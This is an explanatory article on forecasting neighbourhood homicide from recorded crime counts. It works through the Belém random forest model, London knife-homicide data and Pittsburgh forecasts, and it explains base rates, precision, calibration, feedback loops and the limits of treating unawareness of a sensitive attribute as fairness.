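# Forecasting homicide from neighbourhood crime counts: what the forecasts can and cannot justify

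## What does it mean to forecast homicide from neighbourhood crime counts?

Crime forecasting uses past crime records to estimate where or when further crime is likely, or who is likely to commit it. To forecast homicide in a single neighbourhood, a statistical model uses the numbers of threats, thefts, assaults and killings that police recorded there in one month to predict whether a homicide will happen there in the next. Researchers have built such a model for Belém, a city of about 1.4 million people in northern Brazil, and closely related models for London and Pittsburgh. Police departments, chiefly in the United States, have used similar methods to decide where to send patrols.

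*Prediction of Homicides in Urban Centers* (Ribeiro, Meneses and colleagues, 2020) uses a neighbourhood's crime counts for one month to predict whether it will have at least one homicide the next month. The paper illustrates its Belém data with a row for neighbourhood 1 in January 2016, which records 3 threats, 5 thefts and 5 homicides. The row has 34 crime counts in all, including assault, bodily injury and drug trafficking. Its last column holds a 1 because the neighbourhood had a homicide in February; otherwise it would hold a 0. The researchers give an algorithm many such rows with the last column filled in, and it fits a rule linking the counts to the 1s and 0s. They then use the rule to predict the last column for a month that has not happened yet.

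Each row is a neighbourhood-month, or one neighbourhood in one calendar month, so the forecast cannot be narrowed to a street or a week. A row is coded 1 whether there was one death or five, and whether it was a shooting outside a bar or a killing inside a family home.

### Where the counts come from

A recorded offence is one that the police have entered in their records, whether or not anyone later proves it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which police learn of from a victim or witness, from discovered incidents, which they find themselves, for example on patrol or in a search. Thefts are usually recorded because the owner reported them, while drug sales are usually recorded because an officer was there, since neither buyer nor seller has much reason to call.

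The number of reported incidents depends partly on how willing residents are to call the police, and the number of discovered incidents depends partly on where officers spend their time. Ensign and colleagues make this point about PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime locations for police departments. Its only input is incident data, so it forecasts where people will report or discover incidents, which may differ from where crime happens. People want to know about harm, and they measure recorded offences as a proxy for it.

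Homicide is a partial exception because police have less discretion over whether to record a killing than a scuffle. For that reason, *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), a study of how AI language models judge urban districts, uses the homicide rate as an alternative measure that is less sensitive to enforcement bias. So in the Belém row, the last column is probably more reliable than most of the columns used in the forecast.

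The weakness of discovered incidents matters most where there are already many police. Over-policing means more stops, searches and arrests in an area than its level of serious crime warrants. It raises the count of discovered incidents, and a model that treats the higher count as a sign of danger may flag the area. If the department responds by sending more officers, they will discover more incidents. This creates a feedback loop, in which a forecast changes where police go and so changes the data behind the next forecast.

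### Places and people

A place-based forecast predicts where crime will happen, while a person-based forecast predicts who will commit or suffer it and gives a score to each named individual. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a 2026 overview by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, treats these as the two broad families of predictive policing and traces both to the observation that crime concentrates in particular places and among a small share of people.

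The Belém forecast is for neighbourhoods, and even when it is accurate it gives almost no information about any individual resident. For example, if a model gives a neighbourhood of 20,000 residents a 60% chance of one homicide next month, the average resident's chance of being the victim is about 1 in 33,000.

### Why forecasters use other crimes

Homicides are too rare to forecast from past homicides alone. In *Forecasting Knife Homicide Risk from Prior Knife Assaults in 4835 Local Areas*, Massey et al. (2019) tried to forecast where London's 97 knife homicides of one year would occur. At least 4,738 of the 4,835 areas had none. An area with no homicides may be a quiet suburb, or it may be an estate where stabbings are common but every victim so far has survived. To tell the two apart, Massey et al. used the 3,506 non-fatal knife injuries of the preceding year, about 36 for every homicide.

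Counts of less serious violence are high almost everywhere. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* reports 393,927 recorded violent incidents in Chicago's 77 official community areas between January 2020 and April 2025, or about 80 per area per month. The number of crimes matters for forecasting. In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a contest to forecast several kinds of crime in Portland, Oregon. Its early analysis, summarised in *From Crime Mapping to Crime Forecasting* (2019), found that even a naive model could compete where there was enough crime, while sophisticated models failed where crime was rare.

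Counts of common crimes can help forecast homicide only if the two are connected, and one connection is place. Lawrence Sherman and two colleagues studied 323,979 calls made to the Minneapolis police over a year in 1985 and 1986, and found that half came from 3% of the city's addresses and intersections. Small places like these, where recorded crime concentrates, are called hot spots. If serious violence concentrates in the same places as lesser violence, homicide is more likely where lesser violence is frequent.

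The other connection is time, since threats and fights may come before a killing as a quarrel escalates or a new group moves in. Forecasters call minor offences that rise ahead of serious ones "leading indicators". *Leading Indicators and Spatial Interactions* describes a model that uses them to forecast serious property and violent crime one month ahead in 104 square cells, each 4,000 feet on a side. Its inputs include earlier counts of lesser crimes and incivilities in each cell and averages over the cells that touch it, because trouble can spread across a boundary.

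These two connections differ in strength. According to the National Institute of Justice, hot spots are stable over long periods but much less so over short ones, so counts should be better at identifying chronically violent neighbourhoods than at predicting the month in which a calm one becomes violent. The theory may also fit some homicides better than others. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, bases the case for prediction on offenders who keep to familiar places and times, and concedes that this fits robbery and burglary by strangers better than violence within relationships, which includes some homicides.

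### From hot spots to predictive policing

Hot spot policing, which concentrates officers on the few places with the most recorded crime, began with the Minneapolis study. Forecasting serious crime a month ahead is also older than the phrase "predictive policing". *Crime Hot Spot Forecasting* (2002), the final report of a research project, compared methods for making such forecasts by precinct and by grid cell in Pittsburgh.

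The phrase "predictive policing" took hold after 2008, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on the idea. The National Institute of Justice's *Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Program* (2009) invited police agencies to apply for grants. It defined the field as whatever improves police awareness "concerning individuals or locations before criminal activity occurs", so the programme covered both people and places from the start. The institute had expected to make five planning grants but made seven, worth $1,150,845 in total, according to its *NIJ FY09 Predictive Policing Demonstration and Evaluation Program* (2009) record. For the second phase it made two awards totalling $2,016,775. The police departments of Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, put their models into practice, and RAND evaluated them.

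RAND also wrote the guide that later writers treat as the field's founding text. Perry, Mcinnis and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive Policing*, define the subject as the use of analytical techniques, mainly quantitative ones, to identify likely targets for police intervention and to prevent or solve crimes through statistical prediction. They sort the methods into four categories:

- forecasting crimes, meaning the places and times at higher risk;
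- forecasting offenders, meaning the individuals at risk of offending;
- identifying the perpetrators of crimes that have already happened;
- forecasting victims, meaning the groups or individuals at risk of harm.

A neighbourhood homicide forecast belongs to the first category. In its guide, RAND found that nearly every newer method had a conventional counterpart. A regression model, for example, uses more data to do what an analyst did by marking crimes on a map and judging where they clustered. Press coverage of PredPol had implied that software could predict individual crimes, but RAND countered that these programs only estimate the risk that crimes will occur.

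### How to measure whether a forecast is right

If the output is a risk, a single hit or miss is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, so a fair test needs many forecasts. The table below uses invented data for 100 neighbourhood-months. For each one, a model either flagged a homicide for the following month or did not.

| | Homicide happened | No homicide happened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
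| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all neighbourhood-months in which a homicide happens, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of neighbourhood-months with a homicide that the model flagged beforehand, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged neighbourhood-months in which a homicide then happened, here 15 of 25, or 60%. A false alarm is a flagged neighbourhood-month without a homicide. The 10 false alarms make up 40% of the flags but only 12.5% of the 80 neighbourhood-months without a homicide, so a "false alarm rate" is hard to interpret unless its author gives the denominator.

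The model is right in 85 cases out of 100, but a rule of never flagging anything would be right in 80. Accuracy is even more misleading for rarer events. A forecast of no knife homicide anywhere in London would have been right for about 98% of areas in the year that Massey et al. studied, and would have been useless. Flagging everything raises sensitivity to 100% but lowers precision to the base rate. RAND gives the example of an analyst who declares the whole city a hot spot, so that every future robbery falls inside it.

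Any model faces this trade-off between sensitivity and precision, and the base rate limits how high both can be at once. Suppose the same 20 homicide months occur among 1,620 neighbourhood-months rather than 100, and the model still catches 15 of them and wrongly flags one quiet month in eight. It now raises 200 false alarms, and precision drops from 60% to 7%, though the model separates the two kinds of month as well as before.

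Base rates of homicide differ widely between cities. In the Belém data, a homicide followed 1,034 of 2,004 neighbourhood-months, or 52%. In London, at most 2% of areas had a knife homicide over a whole year, and the monthly figure would be below 0.2%. Much of that gap comes from the choice of unit, since larger areas and longer periods are more likely to include at least one killing. Comparing forecast scores between cities therefore means little without their base rates.

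Finally, a model should be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as "the same places as last year" that the model must beat to be worth using. Suppose that the rule "flag every neighbourhood that had a homicide this month" also produces 25 flags in the invented table, and that 14 of them prove right. The model then gets only one more flag right than the rule does. The National Institute of Justice's *The Pitfalls of Prediction* (2013) says that a useful model has to outperform current police practice. This is a demanding test for homicide, because the model's inputs include last month's homicides.

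### What a forecast needs before it can justify action

Using crime counts to decide where to send officers relies on three assumptions, and each can be false while the others are true. The first is that the counts measure something real. If drug arrests rose in a neighbourhood only because a new squad arrived, a forecast that uses those arrests partly reflects the squad's activity.

The second link is that the forecast must be right often enough for the way people use it. With a precision of 60%, four in ten flagged neighbourhoods will have no homicide. That may be acceptable if flagged neighbourhoods get extra street lighting or visits from outreach workers, because residents of wrongly flagged neighbourhoods lose little, but it is harder to accept if they get searches.

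The third link is that the action must help. RAND describes prediction as half of the process and intervention as the other half, and a correct forecast saves nobody if the response is idle or harmful. This link is also awkward to check, because a successful response makes the forecast look wrong. The National Institute of Justice imagines a near-perfect forecast of a gang shooting that sends officers to the right place in time. The shooting never happens, and the officers wonder why they were sent. In the invented table, if patrols prevented the homicides in 5 of the 15 correctly flagged neighbourhood-months, measured precision would fall from 60% to 40%. To tell prevented killings from false alarms, an evaluator has to leave some flagged areas with ordinary policing and compare the two groups.

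## How is such a model built?

Ribeiro and colleagues built the Belém table from 507,065 police reports. They removed about a tenth, leaving 453,932, and counted these by type for each neighbourhood and month. The table has 2,004 rows and 35 inputs: the 34 counts and the month of the year. The last column, which researchers call the label, is 1 if a homicide occurred in the following month and 0 if not.

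Some of the removed reports were duplicates, since two people can report the same crime. Others described no crime, or came from islands and rural districts whose records were too inconsistent to use. The researchers also discarded each report's latitude and longitude because these were inconsistent too. Without coordinates, the model cannot forecast for any area smaller than a neighbourhood.

The paper gives the data period as 2016 to 2018 in one place and 2016 to 2019 in another. *Black Box Model Explanations and the Human Interpretability Expectations* (Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) gives 2016 to 2018. It is a follow-up on the same model by the same lead researcher. The extra year may appear because the label for a December 2018 row comes from homicides in January 2019.

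According to Ribeiro Filho and colleagues, a public security specialist chose the 34 types of report for their direct or indirect link to homicide. The list includes threats, robberies, drug trafficking and homicide itself, but also noise complaints, missing persons, quarrels between neighbours and traffic injuries. Some of the English names are misleading. *Translation of clean data labels*, a glossary the researchers published with the table, translates *roubo* (robbery) as "assault" and *injúria* (a verbal insult) as "injury". The glossary lists 35 counts rather than the paper's 34 because it includes welfare cases.

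### What each choice does to the forecast

The researchers chose monthly counts after finding no strong correlations in daily or weekly ones. Monthly counts also contain far fewer 0s. In an average Belém neighbourhood, 52% of months are followed by a month with at least one homicide. If killings came at a steady rate, the chance of one would be about 15% in any week and 2.4% on any day, so a daily table would be almost all 0s. Daily forecasting is easier for common crimes. *Negative-binomial ensemble filtering for discrete-time Hawkes network reconstruction* (2026) models daily property crime in 16 adjoining areas of Chicago, where the average area has 6.1 such crimes a day.

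A neighbourhood gets the label 1 for a month whether it had one killing or five. This simplifies the problem and balances the two classes, but it discards a lot of information in a city as violent as Belém was. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues cite a 2017 homicide rate of 74.3, the third highest among Brazil's state capitals. If that is the usual rate per 100,000 residents, it means roughly 87 killings a month, or more than one per neighbourhood, so many of the 1s must stand for several deaths. The current month's number of killings is one of the model's inputs, but the model cannot forecast next month's number.

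**Scaling.** The researchers rescaled every count to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the column's lowest value and dividing by the gap between its lowest and highest. If threats range from 0 to 60, a month with 30 threats becomes 0.5. Some algorithms measure how far apart two rows are, and without scaling, differences in the numerous thefts would outweigh differences in attempted murders. Scaling matters little to a random forest, which only checks whether a count is above or below a cut-off. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (2025) found that random forests and similar methods reached high accuracy regardless of the scaling method.

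Scaling does not adjust for population, and the table has no population column. A neighbourhood of 60,000 people will usually have more threats and more killings than one of 6,000, even if residents of both are equally safe. The model may therefore partly learn which neighbourhoods are large.

The table includes only neighbourhoods with records in every month. Belém has 72 neighbourhoods, according to *Cidade das mangueiras* (Maia, 2023), a dissertation on their names. All of them over 36 months would give 2,592 rows, 588 more than the table has. Some of the missing rows belong to the islands, and others to places where a month passed without a usable report. These places are likely to be small or quiet, or to have residents who are reluctant to call the police. Leaving them out raises the base rate. If none of the missing rows had a homicide, the base rate for the whole city would be 40%,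 not 52%. The model has also learned nothing about the places left out.

The number 2,004 is unexpected for a table of this kind because it is not divisible by 36. It equals 167 times 12, which would fit a rule applied separately to each calendar year, with about 56 neighbourhoods in each of three years.

### How a random forest reaches a forecast

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions about their counts, such as whether there were more than 20 threats. To choose each question, the algorithm tries many cut-offs on the training rows and keeps the one that best separates months followed by a homicide from the others.

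The Belém forest measures separation by Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of rows in a group that were followed by a homicide. Impurity is 0 if all rows in the group are alike and 0.5 if they are split evenly, so ten rows, five of them followed by a homicide, start at 0.5. Suppose a question about threats splits them into two groups of five, one with four rows followed by a homicide and the other with one. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If a question about thefts produces groups of five with three and two such rows, the impurity is 0.48, so the tree uses the question about threats.

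A single tree with many questions tends to fit chance patterns in its training rows. A random forest reduces this problem by making its trees differ. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the rows, and at each question it can use only a few randomly chosen columns. In Belém, the best settings were 100 trees, up to 12 questions deep, with about five of the 35 columns available at each question.

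Here are two invented trees. The percentages are the shares of training rows that ended up on that branch and that a homicide followed.

- Tree 1 asks whether there were more than 20 threats. If not, it answers 20%. If so, it asks whether there were more than 40 robberies, and answers 80% for yes and 50% for no.
- Tree 2 asks whether there was a homicide this month. If so, it answers 70%. If not, it asks whether there were more than 3 drug trafficking cases, and answers 45% for yes and 25% for no.

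| | Neighbourhood P | Neighbourhood Q |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 26 | 12 |
| Robberies | 45 | 45 |
| Homicides this month | 0 | 1 |
| Drug trafficking cases | 5 | 1 |
| Answer of tree 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Answer of tree 2 | 45% | 70% |
| Average | 62.5% | 45% |
| Forecast with a 50% cut-off | Homicide | No homicide |

Q has just had a killing but still gets a "no", because its low number of threats outweighs the killing. A forest of 100 trees has no short list of questions that a reader could follow from the counts to the answer, so Ribeiro and colleagues class the random forest as a black box. Of the 11 algorithms they tried, they regard only four as transparent: the single decision tree, logistic regression, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours.

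### How 11 algorithms compared

The researchers trained the algorithms on 70% of the rows and tested them on the other 602. They split the rows at random but kept the proportions of homicide months, neighbourhoods and years similar in both sets, so the training set usually includes other months from the same neighbourhood as a test row. To choose each algorithm's settings, they divided the training rows into seven parts, trained on six and checked the result on the seventh, repeating this until each part had been used as the check.

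The table shows how each algorithm did on the 602 test rows.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Homicide months classified correctly | Other months classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.76 | 76% | 76% |
| LightGBM | 0.75 | 75% | 76% |
| XGBoost | 0.75 | 76% | 75% |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 69% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 67% | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 0.74 | 64% | 85% |
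| CatBoost | 0.74 | 74% | 73% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.72 | 70% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 0.71 | 66% | 78% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.69 | 54% | 84% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 50% | 89% |

Of the 602 test rows, 311 had a homicide in the following month and 291 did not. The random forest's percentages translate into these whole numbers, give or take a row or two for rounding:

| | Homicide followed | No homicide followed | Total |
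|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: homicide | 236 | 70 | 306 |
| Forecast: no homicide | 75 | 221 | 296 |
| Total | 311 | 291 | 602 |

The forest was right in 457 cases. Always forecasting a homicide would have been right in 311.

The random forest's lead over the other algorithms is small. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted counts and turns the sum into a probability, was right in about 447 cases, ten fewer than the forest. On 602 rows, chance can move an accuracy of 76% by a point or two. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the algorithms with a Friedman test, which checks whether one method ranks consistently above another across the seven folds. Of the other ten algorithms, only naive Bayes differed significantly from the forest.

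This does not show that the ten algorithms are equally good. If the researchers ran the test on one pair at a time, as their description suggests, it counts only which algorithm did better in each fold. With seven folds, the result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold only if one algorithm does better in all seven, so the test could easily miss a small but real advantage.

XGBoost and LightGBM build their trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before. In tuning, both did best with trees limited to a single question. Such a model adds up separate effects and cannot learn a combination, such as "threats matter only where robberies are also frequent". The support vector machine also did best in a form that amounts to a weighted sum. These simpler models came within one or two points of a forest whose trees could combine up to 12 questions, so interactions between crimes seem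 to add little to the forecast.

The researchers chose the forest anyway, arguing that homicide is a sensitive subject that calls for the best available performance. They also preferred it because it did equally well on months with and without a homicide, whereas logistic regression missed about 103 homicide months to the forest's 75. But logistic regression raised fewer false alarms, 52 to the forest's 70, and lowering its cut-off below 50% would catch more homicide months while adding some false alarms. Since the researchers want a model that people can inspect, logistic regression was a reasonable alternative.

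The 76% figure also comes from one division of the data. When Ribeiro Filho and colleagues divided the same rows in several other ways, the forest's accuracy ranged from 68% to 81% and averaged about 74%.

### Does leaving out the neighbourhood make the model fair?

The researchers don't give the model the neighbourhood's name, partly because they wanted a method that other cities could copy. Any police force with monthly counts could fill in such a table. They also wanted the model to be fair, and they call it fair because it uses neither local information nor the demographic data of individuals, "avoiding the creation of social stereotypes".

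*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes fairness through unawareness as the view that a system is fair if it makes no explicit use of sensitive attributes such as race or gender. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) notes that some sellers of predictive policing software advertised their models as fair because the models omitted race.

The usual objection to leaving out an input is that the remaining ones can reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this a redundant encoding and concludes that it makes removing the attribute ineffective. A neighbourhood's name is sensitive mainly because it can reveal who lives there, and the crime counts can in turn reveal the name. For example, a district around a bus terminal might record about 90 thefts, 5 noise complaints and 2 family conflicts in a typical month, while a residential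 district records 15, 30 and 20. Anyone with last year's table could identify each district from this month's three counts, and the Belém model uses 34.

The published table withholds neighbourhood names for confidentiality but lists a code for each one beside the inputs. A researcher could therefore test how well the 34 counts identify a neighbourhood by training a classifier to guess the code from them. If there are about 56 neighbourhoods, random guessing would be right about once in 56 tries. A much higher score would mean that the counts carry most of the information in the name.

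Ribeiro and colleagues remark that the forest learns the patterns of crime even though it is never given the neighbourhood's name. They present this as a strength, but one would also expect it if the counts identified the chronically violent places. Using a forecast still requires the name, because police need to know where to go, and the consequences fall on the people who live there.

Leaving an attribute out can even make a forecast less fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, women reoffended less often than men with similar criminal histories, so the gender-neutral score overstated women's risk. Similarly, if residents of one neighbourhood in Belém report almost every threat and residents of another report few, equal counts would mean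 different levels of danger, but a model that leaves out the neighbourhood's name would have to treat the two alike.

The model's fairness therefore depends on whether it raises more false alarms, or misses more killings, in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues published a map in which the largest errors fall in particular neighbourhoods, and suggested that some police stations may have collected their data badly. Another possible cause is that homicide is hardest to forecast where it happens in about half of all months. Removing the name did not prevent these uneven errors, and the map does not show whether they vary with income or race.

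### Forecasting a number instead of a yes or no

Other models forecast how many crimes will happen. The standard starting point is Poisson regression, which uses the inputs to estimate an average number of killings, written λ, for each area and period. The logarithm of λ is a weighted sum of the inputs, so λ cannot be negative. The chance of exactly k killings is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. The chance of no killings is e^(−λ).

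The table shows two invented neighbourhoods that would get the same answer from a yes-or-no model.

| | Neighbourhood R | Neighbourhood S |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of killings forecast (λ) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one killing | 55% | 98% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.1% | 37% |
| Yes-or-no forecast | Homicide | Homicide |

A department with one outreach team to send would want to know that S is expected to have five times as many deaths. A random forest can still provide this kind of estimate. *Crime prediction through urban metrics and statistical learning* (Alves, 2018) used one to predict a quantity from urban indicators and to estimate how much each indicator influences homicides.

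Poisson regression assumes that the variance of the counts, a measure of their spread, equals their average. Homicides usually vary more than that, because they cluster and because some places are far more dangerous than the model's inputs indicate. A forecaster who uses a Poisson model on clustered killings will therefore underestimate how often bad months happen by chance and will mistake some of them for real surges. *Conditional cash transfer programme*, a study of homicide rates in Brazilian municipalities, rejected the Poisson model because the data did not fit its assumption. It used a negative binomial model instead, which has an extra parameter for the additional spread. *A Bayesian spatio-temporal model of variation in homicide rates for El Salvador* also used a negative binomial model, for 262 districts over 20 years. That model multiplies the number of homicides expected in each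 district by the district's relative risk, so it can separate a dangerous district from one where the expected number is high to begin with, which the Belém table cannot do.

*Spatio-Temporal Low Count Processes with Application to Violent Crime Events* (Aldor-Noiman, Brown and colleagues, 2013) presents a model designed for small counts. It uses weekly numbers of rapes, robberies, arsons and aggravated assaults, but not murders, in the 188 census tracts of Washington, D.C., from 2001 to 2008. A tract had none of these crimes in about 59% of the weeks on which the forecasts were based.

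The model assumes that each of this week's crimes "carries over" to next week with some probability, α, and that new crimes arrive at a rate that depends on the tract and the month. The forecast for next week is α times this week's count plus the rate of new crimes. If α is 0.1, this week's count is 3 and the rate of new crimes is 0.5, the forecast is 0.8. Because a single tract has too few crimes to estimate its rate well, the model groups tracts with similar rates and pools their data. It most often found 17 groups. Tracts in the same group were often far apart, which counts against the assumption that risk varies smoothly across a map.

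The researchers fitted the model to the first seven years of data and tested it on 2008. After a week without crimes, its typical error was 0.72 crimes, compared with 0.84 for a simple average of the tract's past weeks. After weeks with three or four crimes, the differences between the methods were too small to distinguish from chance. The model's added complexity helped most in quiet tracts, where police have the least need for a forecast.

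The model's more useful output is the range around each forecast. If a tract averages 1.5 violent crimes a week and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, it will have 4 or more in about 7% of weeks by chance. Among 188 such tracts, about 12 would have that many in any given week. Aldor-Noiman and colleagues propose that police use these ranges to distinguish unusual rises, which may deserve extra officers, from random ones, which would not benefit from them.

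A probability of a homicide, such as the forest's average before the 50% cut-off, is less informative than a full forecast of numbers but better than a yes or no. A city can use it to rank neighbourhoods and can choose its own cut-off according to how bad each kind of error is. If a missed homicide is as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag every area above 50%. If a miss is four times as bad, the right cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Ribeiro and colleagues consider predicting a homicide and predicting its absence equally important, which amounts to choosing 50%. Another city, or another use of the forecast, might call for a different cut-off, which can't be applied to a table of 1s and 0s.

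A stricter test of a model's probabilities is calibration: among all the neighbourhood-months that the model puts at 60%, about 60% should turn out to have a homicide. A random forest's averages are not automatically calibrated, especially when its trees can end in branches with a single training row, as Belém's can, because such a branch gives a probability of 0% or 100% from one month. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, lists reliable uncertainty estimates for rare events among the field's most difficult problems. Calibration would be fairly easy to check in Belém, where about half of the rows are 1s, but in a city with few killings a forecaster might wait years to learn whether the model's 2% forecasts were accurate.

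## How often are the forecasts right?

In tests in Belém, the random forest flagged 76% of the months that were followed by a homicide and correctly cleared 76% of those that were not. A police commander can't work out from these rates alone how likely a killing is in a flagged neighbourhood, because that also depends on the base rate of homicide, which was unusually high in Belém.

### The same model in a safer city

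Belém's base rate is 52%, so a homicide follows 5,200 of every 10,000 neighbourhood-months. The model correctly flags 76% of these (3,952) and wrongly flags 24% of the other 4,800 (1,152). Of its 5,104 flags, 3,952 are therefore correct, a precision of 77%. The table repeats the calculation for two safer cities, assuming the 76% and 24% rates stay the same there.

| Base rate | Months followed by a homicide | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Precision ÷ base rate |
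|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 5,200 | 3,952 | 1,152 | 77% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 760 | 2,160 | 26% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 200 | 152 | 2,352 | 6% | 3.0 |

Precision falls because a safer city has more quiet months for the model to get wrong.

The Belém forest flags 76% of months with a homicide and 24% of months without one, so a flag multiplies the odds of a homicide (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 76/24, or about 3.2, whatever the city. In Belém, a flag raises the odds from 52:48 to about 3.4:1. Where the base rate is 2%, it raises them from 1:49 to only about 1:15. For a flag to be right half the time there, it would have to multiply the odds by 49, so a model with 76% sensitivity could wrongly flag only about 1.6% of months without a homicide.

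In practice the two percentages would probably change too. Neighbourhoods with killings in most months are easy to flag, and a safer city has fewer of them, so sensitivity might drop. But a safer city also has many districts where almost nothing happens, and these are easy to rule out. A forecaster there would also retrain the model and raise its cut-off, accepting more missed homicides to get fewer false alarms.

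### Five levels of risk in London

A London study tested a real forecast at a base rate of 2%. English police records had no code for non-fatal stabbings, and "knife crime" also covers threats and robberies at knifepoint. According to *Knife crime* (2019), the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, the detective John Massey went through thousands of records by hand to find the stabbings. He found 3,543 for the year from April 2016 and could map 3,506 of them. Massey et al. then counted the stabbings in each of London's 4,835 small census areas, which have 1,722 residents on average, and compared the counts with the locations of the next year's knife killings. The police knew the locations of 97 of the 100 killings.

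Harinam and Sherman (2020), in *Targeting Knife-Enabled Homicides for Preventive Policing*, sorted the areas into five levels of risk to divide patrols among them. The last column of the table adds a 95% range for each risk, calculated with the Wilson formula, a standard method for small counts.

| Stabbings in 2016/17 | Areas | Knife killings in 2017/18 | Risk per area | Share of all killings | 95% range for the risk |
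|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 41 | 6 | 15% | 6% | 7% to 28% |
| 5 | 35 | 3 | 9% | 3% | 3% to 22% |
| 2 to 4 | 714 | 30 | 4% | 31% | 3% to 6% |
| 1 | 1,258 | 28 | 2% | 29% | 1.5% to 3.2% |
| None | 2,787 | 30 | 1% | 31% | 0.8% to 1.5% |

The risk rises at every step, but the top figure rests on six killings. One killing more or fewer would have moved it by 2.4 percentage points. For a share p observed in n areas, the Wilson range is

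(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% range. With p = 6/41 and n = 41, this gives 17.7% plus or minus 10.8 points, or roughly 7% to 28%. The true risk in the most dangerous areas could therefore be half the published figure or nearly double it. The data also cannot show whether areas with six or more stabbings are really more dangerous than areas with five, because the two ranges overlap almost completely.

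Massey et al. argue that they need no test of statistical significance because their data cover every area in London rather than a sample. That is right for describing what happened in 2017/18, but a forecast is about a future year, and chance will affect where killings happen in that year too. For example, the paper's highest risk figure, 33%, comes from the three areas that had ten stabbings each, one of which had a killing. None of the four areas with nine stabbings had a killing, and neither did the two areas with twelve and fourteen.

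The difference in risk between the top and bottom of the table is much more certain. Massey et al. calculated from rounded percentages that the risk was 15 times as high in the top group as in areas without a stabbing. The unrounded ratio is 13.6, with a 95% range of about 6 to 31. Even a ratio of 6 would make stabbings a strong guide to where a killing is more likely.

The percentages are less reliable as forecasts because Massey et al. calculated them from the same killings that they were meant to predict. Someone in April 2017 could have guessed that areas with more stabbings would have more killings, but could not have known that the top group's risk would be 15%. The year was also unusual because knife killings in London doubled, from 50 to 100. If the killings in a more typical year followed the same pattern, about 7% of the top areas would have one.

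### Why "69% of homicides in 1.4% of areas" is hindsight

Massey et al. also report that 69% of the knife killings happened in 67 areas, or 1.4% of the areas in London. No area had more than one knife killing that year, so 67 killings necessarily happened in 67 areas. All 97 happened in 2% of areas, and they would have done so even if the locations had been random. The 69% figure therefore does not mean that police could have prevented two-thirds of the deaths by watching 67 places.

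The 67 areas all had at least one stabbing the year before the killing, but so did 1,981 other areas. In April 2017 a forecaster could have listed all 2,048 but could not have picked out the 67 where someone would die. The next table shows what police would have achieved by flagging areas according to their number of stabbings.

| Areas flagged | Number flagged | Killings in flagged areas | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms |
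|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more stabbings | 41 | 6 | 6% | 15% | 35 |
| 5 or more | 76 | 9 | 9% | 12% | 67 |
| 2 or more | 790 | 39 | 40% | 5% | 751 |
| 1 or more | 2,048 | 67 | 69% | 3.3% | 1,981 |
| All areas | 4,835 | 97 | 100% | 2% | 4,738 |

Flagging every area with a stabbing covers 69% of the killings, but it flags 42% of London, and about 29 of every 30 flags are false alarms. Picking the same number of areas at random would have covered about 41 killings, compared with 67 using the stabbing records. The records therefore help, but far less than the 1.4% suggests.

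No row of the table gives both high sensitivity and high precision. Massey et al. call concentrating police on the 41 worst areas the most efficient use of police but also the least effective, because 91 of the 97 killings happened elsewhere. Almost a third of the killings happened in areas where nobody had reported a stabbing the year before.

Massey et al. use "sensitivity" and "specificity" for the share of flagged and unflagged areas where the forecast proved right or wrong, so their "sensitivity" is not the one in the table above, which matters when comparing the paper with others. Of the areas that police would leave unflagged because they had no stabbing, 99% had no killing, which is only slightly higher than the 98% for London as a whole.

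### Small areas and large ones

Forecasting for larger areas can raise precision. Suppose four neighbourhoods each have a 52% chance of a homicide next month, and the killings are independent of one another. A forecast of at least one homicide in the combined district would be right 95% of the time (1 − 0.48⁴), but police would still not know which of the four neighbourhoods to visit. In London, a flagged area is small enough to patrol on foot but will most likely have no killing.

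The same problem affects forecasts of the number of crimes. *Assessment of Crime Forecasting Accuracy for Deployment of Police* (Gorr, Olligschlaeger and Thompson, 2000) tested forecasts of crime in Pittsburgh one month ahead. It found that accuracy depended mainly on how many crimes of a given type a precinct usually had. A precinct needed about 30 or more such crimes a month for the forecast error to fall to 20%. The journal article that followed, *Short-term forecasting of crime* (2003), reports the same main result.

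Chance explains most of that threshold. If crimes follow a Poisson distribution, even a forecaster who knows an area's exact monthly average will typically miss the monthly count by about 74% of the average when the average is 1, 35% when it is 5, 25% when it is 10 and 15% when it is 30. No model can do better, because this error is random. The other five points or so of Gorr and colleagues' 20% would come from the model and from real changes in crime.

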